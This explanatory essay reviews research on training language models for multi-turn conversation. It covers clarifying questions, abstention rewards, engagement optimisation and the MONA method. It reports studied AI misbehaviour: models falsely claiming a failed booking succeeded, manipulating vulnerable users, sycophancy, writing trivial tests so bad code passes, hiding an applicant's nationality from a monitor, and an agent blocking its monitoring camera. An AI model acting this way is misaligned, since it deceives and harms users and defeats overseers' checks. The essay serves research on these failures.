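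Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, tested whether models make poor use of facts in the middle of a conversation. They kept the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, but marked each of the user's earlier messages with a relevance score and the label "confirmed" or "uncertain". The score depended on similarity to the goal, shared words, and a bonus for messages near the middle, because language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts. Average scores across API-call, maths and Python tasks rose from 53.3 to 68.7 for GPT-4o-mini, from 57.3 to 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63.1 to 73.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. These gains closed roughly half of the gap between the models' scores in conversation and their scores on complete requests.

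It is less clear whether the tags worked by pointing out the important messages. In Setti and colleagues' printed example, the method labels the user's actual question "uncertain". On 25 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0 with the real tags and 60.8 with random ones, but 25 problems are too few for that difference to be strong evidence, and the paper gives no score for the same problems without tags. Any prompt that makes the model reread the whole conversation might produce part of the gain. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *MT-OSC* that condensing the chat history also narrows the gap across 13 models, without retraining.

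This explanation is a more direct alternative to myopia. A model trained on far-sighted rewards could still overlook the third of five messages. An ordinary rater who sees the transcript could notice the mistake and rate the reply lower, so a single-turn reward could in principle correct it.

### What the training data leaves out

Models sometimes do worse late in a conversation even when the user has left nothing out. In the benchmark from *TurnWise*, a simulated user asks up to eight related questions, each complete in itself. A judge then compares the model's last reply with the same model's reply to the same question asked alone. If the earlier turns made no difference, the later reply would win 50% of the time. It won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 38.9% for Olmo 3 7B, but 53.2% for Qwen3 8B. Since each question was complete, a failure to ask clarifying questions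 can't explain the losses.

The Ai2 team then trained Olmo 3 7B on different mixtures of data and ran the same comparison.

| Training | Later reply preferred |
|---|---|
| Example answers only | 30.1% |
| Example answers, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 42.9% |
| Preference training on single-turn data | 35.0% |
| Preference training with 10,000 multi-turn conversations added | 41.2% |
| Preference training with 20,000 multi-turn conversations added | 44.2% |

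All of these versions learned from one reply at a time, so the added conversations narrowed the gap without training the model to consider later turns. Single-turn preference training also narrowed the gap, with the figure rising from 30.1% to 35.0%. If reply-level preferences were the main reason for poor later turns, we would expect this training to widen the gap. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model asks for clarification when a request is unclear, which is where a reward that ignores later turns should do the most harm.

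The effects of the data and the reward are also hard to separate when developers choose which prompts to label. For example, InstructGPT's contractors skipped very unclear prompts.

Models may also lack practice at using users' answers to their questions. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned two small models on conversations about financial documents and measured separately whether they chose to ask for clarification and whether their final answer was correct. It concludes that answering well after a clarification is at least as important as deciding when to ask. A model that rarely asks may therefore be choosing sensibly, because it would make poor use of the user's answer.

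### The same model before and after preference training

Researchers can test whether preference training causes a behavior by comparing a model before and after that training. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) did this with Mistral 7B in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They had the model write the supporter's next message at each point in emotional-support conversations between people. They then counted three ways of building shared understanding: follow-up questions, acknowledgements and clarifying questions. They also measured whether the model used these at the same points as the human supporter, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

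Fine-tuning on example answers had no clear effect on agreement. During preference training with DPO, agreement declined steadily for all three (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 across ten checkpoints). How often the model used them changed less consistently.

| | Human | Before DPO | After DPO | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
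| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Preference training made follow-up questions rarer. It did not make clarifying questions rarer, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on real human feedback, PPO lowered the frequency of all three behaviours by an average of 7% and agreement by 39%. DPO lowered frequency by an average of 12% and agreement by 43%.

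The preference data may explain why. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on these labels should discourage questions. But the replies with questions may have been worse in other ways, so the figures don't show that the labels failed to account for later turns. The comparison does show that this stage of training matters, at least for small models from 2023.

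Prompting can easily change how often a model asks questions, without retraining. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate, but the questions still often came at the wrong moment. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a database agent that performed substantially better when instructed to ask more questions before submitting its query. With a target of ten questions, it asked an average of 4.8 about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. So this agent could ask useful questions but normally stopped too early. Either a reward for immediate answers or fine-tuning examples with few questions would produce that habit.

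Some commercial models already find out what the user wants without asking too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole dialogues on whether the model reaches the user's intent, with a penalty for the questions it asks. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. K2-Think V2 often reached the right intent but asked so much that its overall score was strongly negative. We don't know exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-4.1, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers rely on RLHF. If OpenAI did too, then RLHF doesn't always leave a model unwilling to ask questions.

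### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, changed the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths and programming problems that arrived in pieces, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In other versions of the training, they withheld some of the pieces in some conversations, and in those the model earned 1 for writing "Abstain" and 0 for attempting an answer.

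Suppose there is a 70% chance that a problem is missing facts, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time when nothing is missing. If the reward also credits abstaining when facts are missing, answering earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average, while abstaining earns 0.7. Under the accuracy-only reward, abstaining always earns 0, so guessing can never earn less.

In the table, "accuracy kept" is the model's accuracy when the pieces of a request come in separate messages, divided by its accuracy when they all come in one message.

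| Conversations with withheld pieces | Accuracy kept | Abstains when facts are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None (accuracy reward only) | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Training over many turns with only the accuracy reward improved the answers but made the model slightly less likely to wait. Adding the abstention reward in a tenth of the conversations improved both measures.

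These two versions also differ in their data, since only the second included problems with missing facts, but that probably explains little of the gap. Without an abstention reward, every attempt at an unsolvable problem would score 0, so GRPO, the training algorithm, would have no difference in reward to learn from.

Before training, this model lost 41% of its accuracy when a request came in pieces. The accuracy-only reward cut the loss to 36%, and the abstention reward cut it to 28%. The abstention reward removed a little under a fifth of the original loss beyond what the accuracy-only reward did, and about two-thirds remained. These figures don't show how much of the loss the model's earlier rewards caused, because a new reward may not fully undo old training and may also teach skills the model never had.

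Imitation was less effective than the abstention reward. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3-8B on Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies raised its abstention rate from 33.5% to 49.0% but hardly changed the accuracy it kept. With the abstention reward, the model abstained 73.4% of the time when facts were missing, and the accuracy it kept rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

Replying "abstain" is also much easier to learn than asking a good question. The model received the next piece of information whatever it wrote, so it never had to work out what was missing. A real user who got this reply would have to work out what the model needed herself.

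### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers seldom explain how a change in reward affected a product, but OpenAI did so for an update to GPT-4o. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later because the model had become excessively agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

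According to a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Its offline tests and trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

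This is evidence that changing the mix of rewards can noticeably change a deployed model's behaviour. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It also isn't direct evidence about clarifying questions.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement, is a different fault from myopia. Suppose the boiler user writes an insulting letter herself and asks whether it is good. If raters mark down flattery, even a model trained only on single replies will learn to criticize the letter, though it may still guess the tone when asked to write one. A model trained on users' satisfaction with whole conversations could plan many turns ahead and still flatter them, if flattered users are more satisfied. The two faults overlap when agreement pleases the user now and harms her later, as when she sends the letter and the landlord stops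 answering.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could start from an open model with public training data and train four versions from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Two things would vary:

- **The labels.** Raters would judge the candidate replies as they stand, or researchers would rank the same candidates by the average outcome of several continuations.
- **The prompts.** The training requests would all be complete, or a realistic share would have something missing.

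The amount of data, the optimizer and the drift penalty would stay the same, and each version would need several training runs to show how much results vary by chance.

The first measurement would be how training changed the model's preference between asking and answering. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a method that would suit this. It generates a set of summaries once, then measures how likely the same summaries are under checkpoints from different stages of training. For conversations, researchers could write a useful question q and a draft d for each unclear request s, and calculate

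shift = log( π(q | s) / π₀(q | s) ) − log( π(d | s) / π₀(d | s) )

where π₀ is the model before preference training and π is the model after it. With DPO, β times this shift is the difference in reward that the training has in effect assigned to the two replies. If β is 0.1 and the shift is −5, training has valued the question half a point below the draft. Researchers could then check, from real continuations, whether the question or the draft leads to better results.

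The second measurement would be the quality of the final answer in full conversations, preferably with real users. Researchers would then replay the last turn twice, once with the model's earlier replies blanked out and once with all the user's facts gathered into one message. The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Short-sighted labels | Outcome labels lead to more questions on unclear requests but not on clear ones |
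| Too few unclear requests in training | Adding them leads to more questions with either kind of label |
| The model's own earlier guesses | Blanking its replies helps, mostly in the versions that guess early |
| Weak use of scattered facts | Gathering the facts helps all four versions about equally |

The effects of the labels and the prompts may also depend on each other. If none of the training requests calls for a question, outcome labels can't teach the model to ask one. Adding unclear requests may not help either if raters always prefer the draft. The largest change might then appear only in the version with both outcome labels and unclear requests, and no single share of the behaviour could be attributed to the reward.

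## What can go wrong when whole conversations are rewarded?

A conversation-level reward credits a reply for what the user does next, so it can teach a model to ask about the tone of the boiler letter. But it also credits replies that steer the user in ways that don't help her, such as coaxing her into giving a higher rating or keeping her in the chat. How much harm this does depends on what the final reward measures.

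### Three possible targets

Suppose the user with the broken boiler asks the model to improve an angry letter she has written to her landlord. She wants the boiler repaired. The table gives invented results for three ways of handling her request.

| What the model does | Chance of a repair | Her rating at the end (1 to 5) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the insults and rewrites the letter | 80% | 3.8 | 2 |
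| Praises the letter and corrects the spelling | 40% | 4.5 | 2 |
| Rewrites one paragraph per turn | 80% | 4.0 | 6 |

If the reward is the chance of a repair minus 0.02 per turn, the three approaches score 0.76, 0.36 and 0.68, and the model learns to be honest and quick. It learns to praise the letter if the reward is her rating, and to work one paragraph at a time if the reward is how long she stays. Rewarding return visits could also encourage dependence, because a user who never learns what was wrong with her letter has to come back with the next one.

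Flattery can raise the reward for a single reply, so single-turn training can produce it too. Prolonging the work can raise the reward only if later turns count toward it.

The reward may also reflect the goal of someone other than the user. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests messages for a business to send to its customers. The reward is 1 if the customer says they intend to do something the business wants, such as buy a product or share contact details, and 0 otherwise. A customer who sensibly decides not to buy counts as a failure. Staff can edit or reject each suggestion, but they also work for the business, so their review may not protect the customer's interests.

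### Training for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on the app's logs to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score. This selection raised the average length of a conversation by up to 70%, without reinforcement learning or any other change to the chatbot's weights.

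In one experiment, the team compared three reward models with no reward model for thirty days, using separate groups of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

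Selecting for continuation lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, similarly found that among Zo's heaviest users, those with very long sessions had fewer sessions, though this is only a correlation. But even a company that cared only about keeping its users would have reason not to reward long conversations.

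Retention and conversation length don't measure whether users are better off. A lonely user might return every day because the chatbot helps her, or because she has stopped calling her friends.

### Learning whom to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

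Another task rewarded the model for changing what the user did. The user was considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking. If she went ahead, she enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made her more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows how rewarding a model for later turns can encourage manipulation.

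They also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behavior. In therapy-like chats, "gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, and the others rewarded it for good advice. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a reply earns 1 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. Good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98, but a model that can recognize the gameable users and encourage only them earns an average of 1. Targeting these users raises the average reward however small the group is. When 2% of users in the experiment were gameable, the trained model did target them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

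The obvious safeguards didn't work well. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable, and Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm. The experiments therefore show the danger of rewarding feedback that a model can game, but they don't show that a longer horizon increases that danger.

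### When the model can't tell users apart

A model can't target flattery if it doesn't know who wants it. It may then flatter everyone a little more. Suppose a share s of users reward the model for taking their side whatever they have done, and the rest reward an honest verdict. If the model thinks there is a chance q that a user is blameless, the average rewards are

- for taking her side: s + (1 − s)q
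- for criticizing her: (1 − s)(1 − q)

Taking a user's side earns a higher expected reward when q > (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s)), where q is the probability that she is blameless and s is the share of users who seek validation. If no users seek validation, the model must be more than 50% sure that she is blameless. This threshold falls to 33% if 25% of users seek validation, and to zero if 50% do. The lower threshold applies to every user, including those who want honesty.

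Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found this kind of shift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to talk with simulated users, using each user's emotion score at the end of the conversation as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted validation, from 0 to 50%. They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute and other members vote on the answer.

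The untrained model sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation raised that rate by three to four points, while training without such users left it at about 34%. After training with validation-seekers, the model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before (its d′ didn't fall), but it sided with both groups more often.

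Asking for honesty made little difference. The rate at which the model sided with at-fault posters rose by 11 percentage points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. When the model could see each user's goal during training, it mostly limited this behavior to users seeking validation, siding with them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault.

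The effect didn't depend on rewarding emotion directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole dialogue by a language model that had access to neither the user's goal nor the emotion score. Three-quarters of the effect remained according to one of the two judges, and more according to the other. The dialogue still included the user's reactions, so a pleased user probably raised the rating too.

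The results varied between training runs, and the test covered only single replies. The study also had no model trained on reply-level scores for comparison, so it doesn't show that the conversation-level reward was worse than a single-turn reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links the problem to ordinary preference training, which makes a model agree more if imperfect feedback leads the reward to favor agreement. Sycophancy may also have other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it in models without preference training, although this finding didn't replicate on OpenAI's models.

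### A rising score and falling quality

The reward model can also be easy to exploit, as it was in the multi-turn experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. A language model played a counselor and wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

In single-turn training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60%. There was some reason to expect multi-turn training to reduce this, because the reward model's input would include the earlier replies, and it might give the fourth "Okay" in a row a lower score.

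When whole conversations were rewarded, the reward model's score rose throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a separate test of ten-turn counseling conversations, rose at first and then fell. The paper shows this result only as a curve, but it gives figures for single-turn training, where the curve looked similar. In single-turn training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6 and ended at 3.37. Part of that fall may be chance, because the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. But the score for natural, unrepetitive communication averaged 2.52 late in training, compared with 3.29 at the peak, which fits the spread of stock phrases.

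The reward was still an average of reply scores. A reward for the conversation as a whole, such as one based on the patient's progress, might have worked better, or the model might have learned to exploit that too.

The paper's remedy is to keep changing the reward during training. Every five training steps, another language model read a sample of replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote a penalty for each new one it found. With these penalties, the MindEval score stayed high in multi-turn training. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the bad habits was less successful, because the policy mostly developed new ones.

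### Users who are too easy to talk to

Most of this research relies on simulated users, who tend to be more cooperative than real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users often write overly long and polite messages. It also compared the ratings that assistants earned with simulated users and with real ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Giving the simulated users profiles of real users raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70.

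*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) summarizes several studies from the same year. One found that simulated users were too cooperative on τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Another found that an agent's success rate depended on the simulator used. Simulated pupils also tend to show too much knowledge, which could make a simulated teacher look better than it is.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) tests whether a user simulator spreads its request over several turns, as real users often do, and stops when the real user stopped. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compares simulated continuations of 150 real sessions with what the users actually did. It scores wording separately from signs of satisfaction, because a simulator can sound like a user but still behave differently.

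A model trained with an overly patient simulated user can learn to ask too many questions. In the boiler example at even odds, asking is worth 0.8 and drafting 0.7, but the 0.8 assumes that the user always answers. If some users leave when they get a question instead of a letter, and leaving is worth 0, asking is worth 0.8 × (1 − the share who leave). Drafting is then better once more than one user in eight leaves, but training with a simulated user who never leaves would still reward asking more.

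A correlation of 0.77 may be good enough for comparing finished assistants but too low for training one. Training pushes the assistant toward replies that score well with the simulator, and real users may not like some of the highest-scoring ones.

### Noisy credit and high costs

Developers can avoid simulators by training on real conversations, but then each conversation provides only one outcome for many replies. In the counseling experiment, training treated all the replies in a rollout alike. Suppose a rollout's four replies score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.7, while comparable rollouts average 0.75. Training then makes all four replies less likely, including the three good ones.

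Such errors average out, but this can take many conversations. If ten replies contribute equally and independently to the outcome, nine-tenths of the variation in the outcome comes from replies other than the one being measured. Measuring that reply's effect then takes about ten times as many conversations as it would if someone could score its contribution directly.

Rare outcomes make this harder. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues propose collecting conversations through a series of A/B tests, in which different customers get different versions of the assistant. If 2% of conversations end in a sale and a new version raises this to 2.4%, a standard test needs about 21,000 conversations with each version to detect the improvement reliably. Every round of training needs fresh conversations, and real customers are affected if the new version is worse.

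Simulation is faster, but if each candidate reply gets three continuations of two turns, as in CollabLLM, scoring it can require generating six more user messages and six more replies, then judging the results.

### Keeping the model short-sighted on purpose

Myopia can make conversations worse, but it also has a safety benefit. If training gives a reply no credit for later turns, the model has no incentive to manipulate the user to set up a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose keeping this benefit while letting an overseer do the long-term thinking, a method they call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

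Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a reply y in state s to maximize

r(s, y) + the expected rewards from later turns

MONA instead maximizes

r_I(s, y) + r_A(s, y)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the reply improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a group of people with plenty of time, but must not base the estimate on what actually happens after the reply.

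This is close to single-turn RLHF with raters who think ahead, so the model can still learn to ask about the tone. But it gains nothing by dragging out the rewrite, since the later turns don't count towards the current reply's reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that under MONA, the model has an incentive to influence its current reward but not later states or rewards.

In one of the two-step tasks used to test MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that bad code would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests. Both training methods used the same rewards for each step, but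 only ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the code's later score.

In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The team had designed the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but ordinary training taught the model to hide it in the tone of the summary. An English applicant got a more negative summary than a Welsh applicant with identical finances. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision.

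### Must the overseer foresee everything?

MONA is only as good as the overseer's judgement. If she underestimates how much a question would help, the model will draft the letter straight away, just as it does with the short-sighted rater. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could learn from results that asking works, even if nobody expected it to. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts first took for a blunder, played by the Go program AlphaGo. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move.

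Rewarding whole conversations still requires predicting long-term effects, because training can't wait years to find out whether a user has become dependent on a chatbot. Developers have to trust either an overseer's forecast or a measurable stand-in, such as retention. An overseer who misjudges a reply teaches the model to give a bad reply, but an error in a reward for the whole conversation rewards the model for finding sequences of replies that exploit the error, including sequences that no overseer would have approved step by step.

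The overseer could wait to see how the conversation ends before approving each reply, but this would bring back the old incentive. If a series of replies misled her into liking the result, she would approve all of them. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in the loan task when they based approval on a frozen model's decision after reading the summary. The trained model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality.

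This is a serious problem for combining MONA with CollabLLM and REFUEL, which also score a reply by simulating what follows it. A model trained on these scores could learn to manipulate the user over several turns.

MONA does not prevent harmful behavior that earns reward in a single step. The model can still praise the angry letter if the overseer likes praise, or persuade her that a bad reply will work out well. The case for MONA is also weaker when the model knows more than the overseer, although she could use other models to help her judge.

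Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think the harm these systems can do is limited enough that developers should try better monitoring first.

Training that looks a limited number of steps ahead may also help. In a simple grid world, the team varied the accuracy of the overseer's forecasts and the number of steps that training took into account. With inaccurate forecasts, a fully short-sighted agent did poorly, while one that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera that monitored it. Some intermediate horizons were long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short to reward the tampering. A chat developer could limit the look-ahead to a few turns, though one turn is enough to reward a false claim about a booking.
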